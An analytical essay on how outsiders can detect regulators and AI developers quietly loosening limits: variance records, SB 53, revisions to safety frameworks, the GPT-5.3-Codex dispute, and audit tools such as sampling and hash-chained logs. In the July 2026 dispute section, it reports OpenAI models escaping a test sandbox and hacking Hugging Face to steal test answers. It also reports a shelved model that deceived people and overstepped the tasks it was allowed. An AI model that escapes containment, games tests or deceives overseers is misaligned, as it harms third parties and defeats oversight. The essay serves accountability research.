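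According to the law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*, Congress could already request all the licensing information that Commerce must now send it annually. Automatic reporting matters for detecting undisclosed changes because a committee would otherwise have to suspect a change before it could request records about it.

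However, the law covers only buyers that are both in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and on one of two government lists of restricted companies. If Commerce received 100 applications to sell AI chips to China, refused the ten for listed companies and approved the other 90, the report to Congress would show ten applications and no approvals.

The public gets only aggregate statistics, which have the same gap but might still show a trend. If Commerce approved 10% of applications for listed companies one year and 60% the next, outsiders would have good reason to think it had become more lenient, unless the mix of goods had changed. The law doesn't require Commerce to report its reasons for each decision or a licence's conditions and expiry date, so even the committees could struggle to tell whether it was treating similar companies alike.

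Committees can publish more than Commerce does, as the House chair did in November with the data on chip sales to China, so whether such data stays confidential depends partly on politics.

### The gas turbines in Memphis

Outsiders can sometimes check a variance by looking at what it permits. The best-known example in AI concerns air pollution permits. xAI powered its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, partly with gas turbines because the local grid couldn't supply enough electricity in time. In January 2025, it applied to the Shelby County Health Department for a permit to run 15 turbines.

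That spring the Southern Environmental Law Center, a nonprofit that represents local groups, published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines at the site. The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, said only 15 were running. The law center then released thermal images in which at least 33 were giving off heat.

The thermal images showed how many turbines were running, but not whether xAI was breaking the law, because that depended on the scope of an exemption for portable engines. The health department said the exemption covered turbines on site for less than 364 days, which would let xAI run all 35 without a permit for almost a year. The law center argued that the exemption didn't cover turbines like these. If so, xAI was in breach, and the department had relaxed the rule in practice by reading the exemption too broadly.

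In July 2025, the department granted a permit for 15 turbines. In January 2026, the federal EPA made clear in a new rule that turbines of this kind need air permits even if they are portable or temporary. That supports the law center's reading, though the EPA was setting a general rule and did not penalize xAI.

The exemption was hard to monitor because, on the department's reading, it applied automatically. xAI didn't need an individual decision, so residents had no document giving a reason or an end date. To check the 364-day limit, they would have needed to know when each turbine arrived. Photographs helped because the mayor had claimed that a specific number of turbines were running. Few variances for AI involve equipment that shows up on a thermal camera, as a turbine does, or leave any similar physical trace. For example, a government tool looks the same after it has been moved from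 "high-impact" to "pilot".

### A model variance record

A standard public record would let outsiders follow most variances without photographs or leaks. The record below combines ACUS's recommendations and OMB's waiver rules, with some additions to detect reclassification. In this hypothetical example, a regulator lets a developer release a model trained with 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP before outside testers have finished evaluating it.

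| Field | Example entry | Route to a looser limit that it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent number | 2027-014, replacing 2026-031 | A variance that officials keep renewing under new names |
| Rule and version | Testing rule, section 4, text of 1 March 2027 | A changed number or definition, since readers can compare versions |
| Type of decision | Waiver (other choices: exemption, licence, pilot, finding that the rule doesn't apply) | Reclassification |
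| Recipient and model | Example Labs, Model X | A variance for a favoured company |
| Requirement lifted | Outside testing before release; incident reports still due | A variance that is wider than its title suggests |
| Measured value and method | 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, including post-training | A different number applied in practice, or a changed counting rule |
| Interpretation relied on | "Release" includes access for paying business customers | A new reading of the same words |
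| Reasons and evidence | No qualified tester free until June; summary of internal tests attached | A variance on weak or inconsistent grounds |
| Official and date | Deputy director, 3 April 2027 | A variance written afterwards to excuse a breach |
| Start, end and renewals | 5 April to 5 July 2027; no renewals | A temporary variance that becomes permanent |
| Checks since the decision | Inspected 10 May; testing under way | A regulator that has stopped measuring or enforcing |

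The regulator would also publish a yearly reconciliation showing how many models the rule covered at the start of the year, how many entered and left its scope, and why. It would report how many variances it had granted, refused and ended, and would state if none were in force. The number of refusals is useful because a regulator that grants 12 requests out of 12 is probably applying a different standard from one that grants 12 out of 60.

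The most important addition to the record is the type of decision. If only waivers require a record, officials have a reason to call a waiver something else. A finding that a rule doesn't apply should therefore need the same form, level of approval and renewal date as a waiver.

The extra paperwork would be modest. Kupor's memo already includes sample wording for waivers of the safeguards on hiring tools. The wording covers the safeguard waived, the reason, the remaining controls, the scope and the duration. The memo also advises agencies to put waivers and findings that a use isn't high-impact in separate documents, which makes each easier to count.

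Some fields would sometimes have to stay confidential, such as the names of chip buyers or of companies with early access to a powerful model. A regulator could then publish the record without the recipient's name and give the full version to a legislative committee. OMB's rule that agencies must count the waivers they withhold is a good precedent. The regulator should also set a date for releasing the name, because the reason for secrecy may no longer apply within a year.

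The record would work least well against a regulator that stops enforcing a rule and writes nothing down, because there would be no decision to enter. But the yearly reconciliation would still show how many models the rule covered. If it listed 20 models, no variances and no inspections, outsiders would have reason to ask how the regulator knew anyone was complying.

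## Changes to company safety frameworks, in wording and in interpretation

A company can depart from a safety framework it wrote itself without a variance, either by rewriting the framework or by keeping the text and interpreting it as requiring less than people thought. Outsiders can usually detect a rewrite by comparing the old and new texts. A new interpretation is much harder to detect, and the best-documented example became public because the company mentioned it in a safety report.

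### What California requires

SB 53 made these frameworks legally binding on large developers in January 2026. According to the text in AGORA, a developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

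The statute doesn't define "material modification". It also doesn't require a developer to get approval before loosening its framework, or to show that the new version is as protective as the old one. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a very low floor, because a company can choose and change its own plan as long as it doesn't violate the plan or lie about it.

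The 30-day period allows a developer to relax its framework before announcing the change. Suppose a developer's framework requires outside testing before each release. The developer drops this requirement on 1 March, releases an untested model on 2 March and publishes the new framework on 31 March. For 29 days, anyone comparing the model with the published framework would conclude that the developer was in breach, but it might not have been, because it had already dropped the requirement. A court might decide that the published version binds the developer until it publishes another, but the statute doesn't include this rule.

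SB 53 provides a partial remedy by requiring a public report on each new frontier model. Large developers must use the report to summarize their risk assessments, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took to follow their frameworks. In the example, readers of the 2 March report should be able to see that nobody outside the company had tested the model, even if they didn't yet know why.

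Developers may also redact a published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore discover later that a developer had changed a redacted threshold, but a member of the public comparing two redacted versions could not.

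### Who sees updates under the EU code

AI providers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models carry systemic risk must assess their safety frameworks at least every 12 months. Each time they update a framework, they record the version number, the date, and how and why they changed it in a change log. METR (2025) wrote a template for companies with separate sections on what should trigger such an assessment and what it should contain.

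Signatories must give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of any update to their safety frameworks within five business days of confirming it. They publish only a summary, without sensitive details, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

OpenAI's public *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its complete framework under SB 53 and a summary of a longer framework under the EU code. OpenAI promises to publish a change log, with its reasons for material updates, within 30 days. Suppose the longer framework put a model in the second-highest cyber tier if it solved 50% of a set of test problems, and OpenAI raised that threshold to 70%. The AI Office would receive the new figure within about a week, but the public summary contains no test-score thresholds, so OpenAI might not need to change it.

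### How to compare versions

Readers can compare versions of a framework only if somebody has kept the old ones. METR's *Published company policies* indexes frameworks by company and date. It lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, five of them published since February 2026. A reader who compares each version only with the one before could find eight small changes and miss that they add up to a large one, so comparing the first version with the latest is also worthwhile.

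Comparing versions of a safety framework can be quick. *Side by Side Comparison of RSP Versions* introduces a website that displays the versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy next to each other, and reports that reading all of them took a little over an hour. It concludes that the policy had clearly shifted from making commitments towards something more like a reporting policy.

In a change log, the company describes the changes it thought worth mentioning, in its own words. A redline marks every insertion and deletion between two versions, which makes it harder to leave a change out. Anyone with both versions can make one in minutes using ordinary software.

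Automated monitoring helps with the first step, noticing new material to read. ConductAtlas' *AI governance observatory* archives and compares the policies of 59 AI platforms. In August 2026, ConductAtlas (2026) reported an update to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, but OpenAI had only replaced an item in a list of featured articles. The comparison covered just eight sentences, so the tool was evidently monitoring the web page about the framework rather than the 20-page PDF. It might have missed a change to the PDF.

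Each threshold has a trigger, a safeguard that follows from it, and sometimes an exception. A company can loosen the safeguard or the exception without changing the trigger, so a reader who checks only the triggers can miss the change even with a perfect redline. OpenAI's two current frameworks show why readers need to check all three.

| OpenAI's highest level for cyber risk | *Preparedness Framework*, April 2025 | *Frontier Governance Framework*, May 2026 |
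|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Critical": finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or carries out novel attacks from a high-level goal | "Tier 3": nearly identical wording |
| Safeguard | OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard | OpenAI doesn't deploy the model unless it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and may continue development if the remaining risk is acceptable |
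| Exception | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without them, under certain conditions | None stated, but OpenAI applies mitigations "as appropriate" |

The pledge to halt development in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is missing from the company's newer Frontier Governance Framework. This isn't a secret relaxation, because the newer framework did not replace the older one. When announcing the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. But OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, so the halt pledge seems to fall outside the legal duty to comply with a published framework.

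If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's SB 53 framework before May, as its critics assumed in February, naming a different document was arguably a material modification in itself. The halt pledge could still put OpenAI in violation of SB 53, because the law also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A pledge OpenAI never meant to keep might count as misleading, but one it kept for a year and then withdrew probably wouldn't.

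TensorFeed reports that Anthropic has similarly kept a separate framework for SB 53 since December 2025 and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Anyone comparing versions has to check which document was binding at each date.

The newer OpenAI document is stricter in some respects. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, whereas the Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer document also covers harmful manipulation, although it sets no tiers for it. OpenAI had removed a similar subject from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier.

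### Revisions by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI

Anthropic's policy uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more dangerous. In September 2023, the company promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it couldn't rule out that the model would help novices build biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the policy in force at the time did not define ASL-4.

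An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After publication, the company added that its current policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that Anthropic had originally also promised "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model was getting close to the threshold, and that these were still missing.

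Anthropic had disclosed that it dropped the promise, but in places where few people would look. The change was missing from its main version history but appeared in a redline PDF linked from the same page and, as a reader of the article found, in the log at the end of version 2.1. It is therefore fair to say that the company made the change quietly, but not that it did so secretly. Someone who remembered a sentence from 2023 noticed the change only seven months after the company made it.

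The spokesperson also denied that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer must propose each change, and the board must approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable. This process makes a careless change less likely, but it doesn't help outsiders find out about a deliberate one.

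In February 2026, Anthropic was much more open about version 3.0, although it gave up more. It withdrew its pledge not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. It replaced the pledge with regular risk reports and a public safety roadmap, according to Quantilus' *AI Safety Promises Are Changing Here's How to Protect Your Organization*. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful rivals carried on, the world could end up less safe. Because Anthropic had disclosed the change, people could dispute that argument straight away.

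The new version makes some later relaxations harder to detect, because it contains fewer firm promises to compare with Anthropic's conduct. But the risk reports should provide more evidence of what the company does, and METR has reviewed some of them.

Google changed how it defines a threshold for cyber risk. Under version 2 of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model reached the first level of "cyber uplift" if it could significantly assist high-impact attacks and make them at least ten times cheaper. Version 3 appeared in September 2025, two months before Gemini 3 Pro. Under this version, a model reaches that level if it would help enough with such attacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Google announced that it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest controls, but readers had to compare the two versions to see how the cyber threshold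 had changed.

The change drew attention because it came after Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was close enough to the old level to set off an early warning, and before it judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the new level. This isn't enough to show that Google loosened the threshold. A model that cut the cost of an attack from $500,000 to $50,000 would meet the old test, but would meet the new one only if Google also expected severe additional harm. A model that made very destructive attacks only five times cheaper might meet the new test but not the old one. However, the new definition is harder for outsiders to apply, because expected harm depends on many of Google's own assumptions, while outsiders can at least try to measure a cost.

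OpenAI's April 2025 revision added a clause that lets the company lower its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must assess that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge it, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI described the clause in the post that announced the revision.

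The duty to acknowledge an adjustment is unusually helpful to outsiders, but the clause sets no deadline for doing so. It would also let OpenAI weaken its safeguards considerably if a rival had almost none. OpenAI may be able to reach much the same result without the clause. Its Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews safeguards, may consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The framework does not require OpenAI to acknowledge publicly that this factor changed the decision.

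Longterm Wiki reports that OpenAI also removed a provision in the same revision without noting it in the change log. The provision appears to be a promise in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) to test versions of a model fine-tuned for a particular kind of misuse. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out in 2025 that the promise was gone. The new text mentions fine-tuning for cases where OpenAI will release the model's weights.

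In a change log entry on the subject, OpenAI wrote that it had provided "more detail" on how it draws out a model's full capabilities and would consider a range of techniques. A reader could easily think that testing had become more thorough. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) likewise emphasizes a sharper focus and stronger requirements. The framework did become stronger in some ways, but readers would have had to compare the framework's old and new versions to discover the change to fine-tuning.

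### What the frameworks commit companies to

Comparing versions of a framework works best when its commitments are specific. Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed how specific the commitments are in twelve companies' frameworks. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and published quotations and reasons for all 780 scores.

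Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with methods already in use. The gap between the median and this best-practice score was widest for governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. The median there was 20%, and the best-practice score was 75%.

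Low scores matter for detection because a company can easily relax a vague commitment without changing its wording. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. If a company stated its risk limit as a figure, outsiders could see when it changed. Most companies instead use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened commitments over time without clear justification. They found that outsiders can't easily distinguish such weakening from legitimate adaptation without change logs and stated reasons.

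The study has acknowledged limits. It scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, and it scored whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. Some of the scoring was subjective. The frameworks have changed a good deal since 2025, so the ranking is out of date, although the published criteria would let someone repeat the exercise on current versions.

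Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, used a different method, examining which actions the framework demands, encourages, discourages, refuses or merely allows. They concluded that it guarantees no mitigation practices. One provision that supports their conclusion allows OpenAI's leadership to reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The method would also be useful for comparing versions of a framework. If a company changed "we will pause" to "we may pause", the method would identify a demand that had become a permission, which a redline would show only as a one-word edit.

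### The wording behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The February 2026 dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex centered on a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. One column defines High cyber capability without mentioning autonomy. Another lists the safeguards for that level, including protection against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for "large-scale internal deployment". In a column between them, OpenAI describes the risk that models able to get around its technical controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise its handling of all other risks.

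The Midas Project treated that phrase as part of the explanation for the safeguard, but OpenAI treats it as a condition. The company wrote in the model's safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), that it had "recently realized" the wording was ambiguous and would make the meaning more explicit in future versions of the framework.

The Midas Project's interpretation is more natural, because the other safeguards in the same cell apply to every model with High cyber capability, and nothing in the cell marks this one as different. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him.

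OpenAI's position also has some support in the framework, which elsewhere mentions a safeguards report on misalignment under the heading of long-range autonomy. This suggests that OpenAI linked the two from the start. The best evidence that the ambiguity was real is an outside comparison from April 2025, ten months before the dispute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use.

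Under the stricter interpretation, OpenAI's report makes it fairly clear that the company fell short. OpenAI monitored the model's internal use only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this did not prevent harm in the way a safeguards report on internal deployment would require.

Under OpenAI's interpretation, the deciding factor is whether the model had long-range autonomy. One of the proxy tests OpenAI used to reach its conclusion was TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The system card describes "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated attacks and reports that US government testers saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of work.

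These results don't settle the question, because OpenAI's definition requires the model to carry out a long series of actions sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack, without human direction and with social engineering where needed. A model could work for tens of hours in a test and still be unable to do that.

OpenAI handled two similar uncertainties differently, which counts against it. It had no definitive evidence that the model had High cyber capability, but applied the cyber safeguards because it could not rule this out. It could not measure long-range autonomy well either, but concluded that the misalignment safeguards were not needed.

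### Whether a clarification is a material modification

If OpenAI's note on 5 February was a material modification, and the Preparedness Framework was then its framework under SB 53, the company had until 7 March to publish a modified framework and a justification. A note in a model's safety report, with a promise to edit the framework later, would probably not have met this requirement.

One can argue that OpenAI's explanation of its framework was not a modification. OpenAI had not changed a word of the framework, and the duty to publish "the modified frontier AI framework" seems to assume that a new text exists. Also, if every explanation counted as a modification, companies would have a reason to explain less.

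The opposing argument is that the note had the same effect as a change to the wording. Most people who read the framework in January would have expected a model with High cyber capability to need misalignment safeguards before large-scale internal use, but after the note they would not. If OpenAI had instead added "if the model also has long-range autonomy" to the table, few people would have doubted that the change was material.

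A court could treat a new interpretation as a clarification if the old text reasonably allowed it, and as a change if not. OpenAI has a decent chance of passing that test, since at least one careful outsider had been unsure how to read the old text. But the test would favor companies that draft vaguely. If a framework requires "appropriate" testing, the company could reinterpret that word repeatedly without any of the new readings counting as a modification.

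SB 53's protection for honest mistakes would help OpenAI only partly. A statement about compliance isn't unlawful if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. But this exception doesn't apply to the separate duty to comply with the framework.

Companies could avoid most of this argument by recording interpretations in the framework's change log. Whenever an interpretation determines whether a safeguard applies to a particular model, the company would publish an entry before releasing that model. For GPT-5.3-Codex, the entry would have named the model, quoted the disputed phrase, and explained why OpenAI thought the safeguard did not apply. Outsiders could still have disagreed, but they would have known that OpenAI had made this decision.

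### The dispute over OpenAI's "Critical" level

A more serious dispute began on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had escaped from an isolated test environment. They used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

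Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* that several experts thought this met OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability. If so, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Johnston said a plain reading pointed to Critical, because the models had worked independently over a weekend and linked several unknown flaws.

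Johnston also saw that OpenAI could dispute this, because the definition refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the attack may not have involved the most severe kind, such as one that gives deep control of an operating system. But a model can also qualify by carrying out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal, and that part of the definition doesn't mention severity. Whether that part applies depends on how novel the attack was and whether Hugging Face counts as a hardened target.

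OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's specific questions about the threshold. A spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. The lack of an answer was poor evidence that OpenAI had relaxed the limit, since the company may not have decided yet, four days after the disclosure.

On 7 August, OpenAI determined that a different model, its upcoming Astra, might have critical cyber capabilities. It announced this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In the post, OpenAI treats the evidence on Astra as separate from the Hugging Face incident and doesn't say whether the models in that incident had met the threshold.

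OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. It also required the strictest security for work involving Astra and monitored every use of the model with tools. Some Astra training and testing continued because it met the new requirements, but many other workloads remained paused.

It's unclear whether this satisfied the pledge to halt development. The pledge applies "until" OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, so development can resume once OpenAI has written that standard, and it decides what is good enough. In the post, it said it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements. That might comply with the "until" condition, though anyone who expected all work on Astra to stop would see a breach. To settle the question, an investigator would need the date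 OpenAI adopted a Critical standard and a record of the training it ran before then.

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models reached Critical capability. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after deciding that Astra might already have reached that level, it still described the update as a future step. OpenAI had not promised to update the framework first, but the delay meant it was applying its highest threshold before it had finished writing the rules for it.

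The July incident also revived the February dispute. Johnston said that the model that hacked Hugging Face clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the misalignment safeguards were. OpenAI acknowledged in August that its earlier monitoring had not covered all training runs and other uses of models with tools. This is much more like evidence of a breach than of a new interpretation. Under either side's reading of the table, OpenAI needed to have the safeguards in place once a model had both capabilities and OpenAI used it internally on a large scale.

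### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state is suing under the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also claims that OpenAI's development and testing created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a considerable number of people.

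California alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the Attorney General called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test its models in a flawed environment. He also argues that the company's promises about safety and security are deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

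The suit doesn't appear to be the first enforcement of SB 53, because none of these three accounts mentions the statute. The state could still use SB 53 indirectly, since a violation of another law can count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. But the penalties requested are $2,500 per violation for each defendant, far below SB 53's maximum. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $200,000 per defendant. It could be much higher if the court counted each person OpenAI had misled.

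The state is mainly challenging what OpenAI did and what it told the public. The accounts also don't describe an allegation that OpenAI secretly changed a threshold or reinterpreted its framework. A ruling could therefore leave open whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed misalignment safeguards, whether the July models were Critical, and what counts as a material modification.

The case has already produced information that comparing documents could not have. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which was more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. These were OpenAI's own reports of losing control, not confirmed attacks on other companies. The state still accuses OpenAI of withholding answers and says the full extent of the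 problem is unknown.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the Attorney General's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

### The model that OpenAI held back

In at least one case, OpenAI seems to have kept to its standards even though that meant not releasing a model as planned. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it had permission to do.

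OpenAI's cancelled release is better evidence than a promise in a framework, because the company gave up revenue and let its competitors get ahead. But the account of the cancellation is still OpenAI's own, and it doesn't include the pass mark.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Outsiders can't tell from the release alone whether the new model met the standard that GPT-6.1 had failed or whether OpenAI had lowered it. Suppose the limit in September was deception in 2% of test cases and GPT-6.1 scored 4%. If GPT-6.2 scored 1.5% on the same test, the model had improved. If it scored 3%, OpenAI had either raised the limit or ignored it. Outsiders could tell which had happened if OpenAI published both scores, the limit and any change to the test.

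## Third-party audit and inside disclosure

An auditor could settle the question about GPT-6.2 Astra without OpenAI publishing its test scores. OpenAI would show the auditor both models' results and the limits it applied in September and November, and the auditor would tell the public whether the limit had changed. Some developers now give outside evaluators access, mostly on terms the developers set. If nobody wrote a decision down, an auditor may miss it, and outsiders then depend on an employee who is willing to report it.

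### What an auditor must see

To find a relaxed threshold, an auditor needs four kinds of record:

- the dated limit, meaning every version of the threshold, its pass mark and its counting rules, with the date each took effect
- the evaluation results for every model, including unreleased ones
- the decision record, which states who judged a model to be above or below the threshold, when, and on what reading of the text
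- the list of exceptions, including pilots and findings that the rule doesn't apply

Suppose a company's framework requires extra security for any model that solves 50% of a set of hacking problems. Model A scored 54% in March and got the extra security, but Model B scored 57% in October and didn't. The results show only that the company treated the two models differently. If it raised the pass mark to 60% in August, it relaxed the threshold. If the pass mark is still 50% but Model B is on the list of exceptions, it granted a variance. If Model B isn't on the list, the decision record might show that a manager had begun to count a problem as solved only after three successes in a row. If none of the records explains the difference, the company probably broke its own rule.

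Auditors need the raw results because summaries can contain mistakes. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* treats a survey of only 16 staff as the main support for Anthropic's finding about what the models could do. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of evidence that appeared later, but thought the report hadn't shown it.

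### Sampling and withheld records

An auditor who can't read every record can read a random sample. Suppose 2% of a licensing office's decision records depart from the rule. Each record drawn has a 98% chance of being in order, so the chance that 100 records are all in order is

0.98^100 ≈ 0.13,

and the auditor has an 87% chance of finding at least one departure. Reading 149 records would raise this to 95%.

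The calculation assumes that the auditor samples from all the records. If the office removes the departures before handing over the files, the auditor has no chance of finding one, even by reading every file. Removing only some of them also makes detection much less likely. The table assumes 10,000 records, of which 200 depart from the rule.

| Departures the office withholds | Chance that a sample of 100 contains at least one |
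|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Half | 64% |
| 90% | 18% |
| All | 0% |

A frontier developer probably makes far fewer decisions of this kind, perhaps 50 a year. The auditor can read them all, but 2% of 50 is one record, which the company could hide by withholding a single file.

An auditor therefore has to test whether the set of decision records is complete. Financial auditors test completeness by starting from evidence outside the ledger, such as delivery notes, and checking that each item has an entry. An AI auditor could start from a list of every model the company released or gave to its own staff, and ask for the decision record for each. Numbering the records in sequence also helps, because a missing number is easy to spot if nobody can renumber the records later.

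### Logs that reveal later edits

A company can make later edits detectable by keeping its records in an append-only log, which allows new entries but no changes to old ones. The log uses hashes, the short codes that change if anyone alters a file. For each new entry, the company computes a hash from the text of that entry together with the previous hash:

hash 2 = H(entry 2, hash 1)

hash 3 = H(entry 3, hash 2)

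H is the public procedure that turns text into a code. Each hash depends on every earlier entry, so if somebody edits entry 12 in a log of 300, hash 12 and the 288 hashes after it change.

The company could cover up the edit by recomputing all of these hashes. To rule this out, it has to give the latest hash to someone outside at regular intervals. Suppose it sends the latest hash to an auditor every Friday. In late April, it writes an approval dated 3 March for a model it released on 10 March. If it inserts the approval among the March entries, the recomputed hashes won't match the ones the auditor already holds. It has to add the approval at the end, where its position shows that it was added in April. If there are several auditors, they should compare the hashes they received, in case the company is keeping a different log for each.

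Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind. Under Certificate Transparency, the organisations that issue website certificates (which confirm a site's identity) record them in append-only logs. These logs arrange their hashes in a tree, so checking one entry among a million takes only about 20 hashes. Chrome rejects most new certificates without proof of logging, so website owners have a strong reason to get theirs logged.

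A similar rule could make a log of AI variances nearly complete. If the law made a waiver void unless it was logged, the company receiving it would insist on an entry before relying on it. But hashes show only that an entry hasn't changed since somebody made it, not that it was true, and the log would still omit any decision that officials made orally and never recorded.

SB 53 doesn't require such a log, and its text, as reproduced by AGORA, doesn't require developers to store their unredacted documents in a way that would reveal edits.

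### How much access, data and compute an audit needs

Companies often resist giving auditors access to the inside of a model because it could expose trade secrets or personal data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much this access helps, and whether auditors without it can compensate with more queries or computing power.

The researchers simulated audits in which a small neural network, called a probe, serves as the auditor and is trained to answer an audit question from the information it is given. At the lowest level of access, it gets only the model's answer. At higher levels, it gets the probabilities or raw scores behind the answer, and then the model's internal layers, starting with the one closest to the output. They also varied the number of queries and the size of the probe, and ran each combination 64 times.

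For two of the three tasks, they measured how often the probe ranked a random dishonest response as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Audit question | Models audited | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| How far apart are the model's average predictions for two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 for larger probes, and more access by only 0.01 to 0.03 |
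| Did the developer pass off the model's response to a different input as the real one? | 1,500 small classifiers | With answers alone, the probe scored about 0.5 however many queries it had |
| Is a language model's reply a lie? | Four open-weight language models | With one internal layer, 100 transcripts gave 0.92, but 3,000 transcripts without any gave only 0.90 |

The question about substituted responses most closely resembles a company faking its evaluation results. Access made the most difference on this question, but even full access raised the average score only to about 0.69, even though the simulated developer wasn't also trying to fake the internal layers. For lies, combining one internal layer with 3,000 transcripts gave a score of 0.98, and further layers added very little.

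The lie detectors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie they hadn't seen in training, and on one kind it was close to chance. An auditor often won't know in advance what kind of deception to look for, so 0.67 is probably the more realistic figure.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies can sometimes trade one resource for another, for example by agreeing on more queries in place of deeper access. This is useful in negotiations over testing a model, but it doesn't help an auditor looking for a changed threshold, because no number of queries to the model would show that a manager had raised it. The researchers say that others could extend their method to documents and logs, which would come closer to addressing this problem.

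### METR's work at Anthropic

The most detailed recent example of an outside review of a threshold comes from Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes this threshold as the point where the company's AI lets it make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its own AI development.

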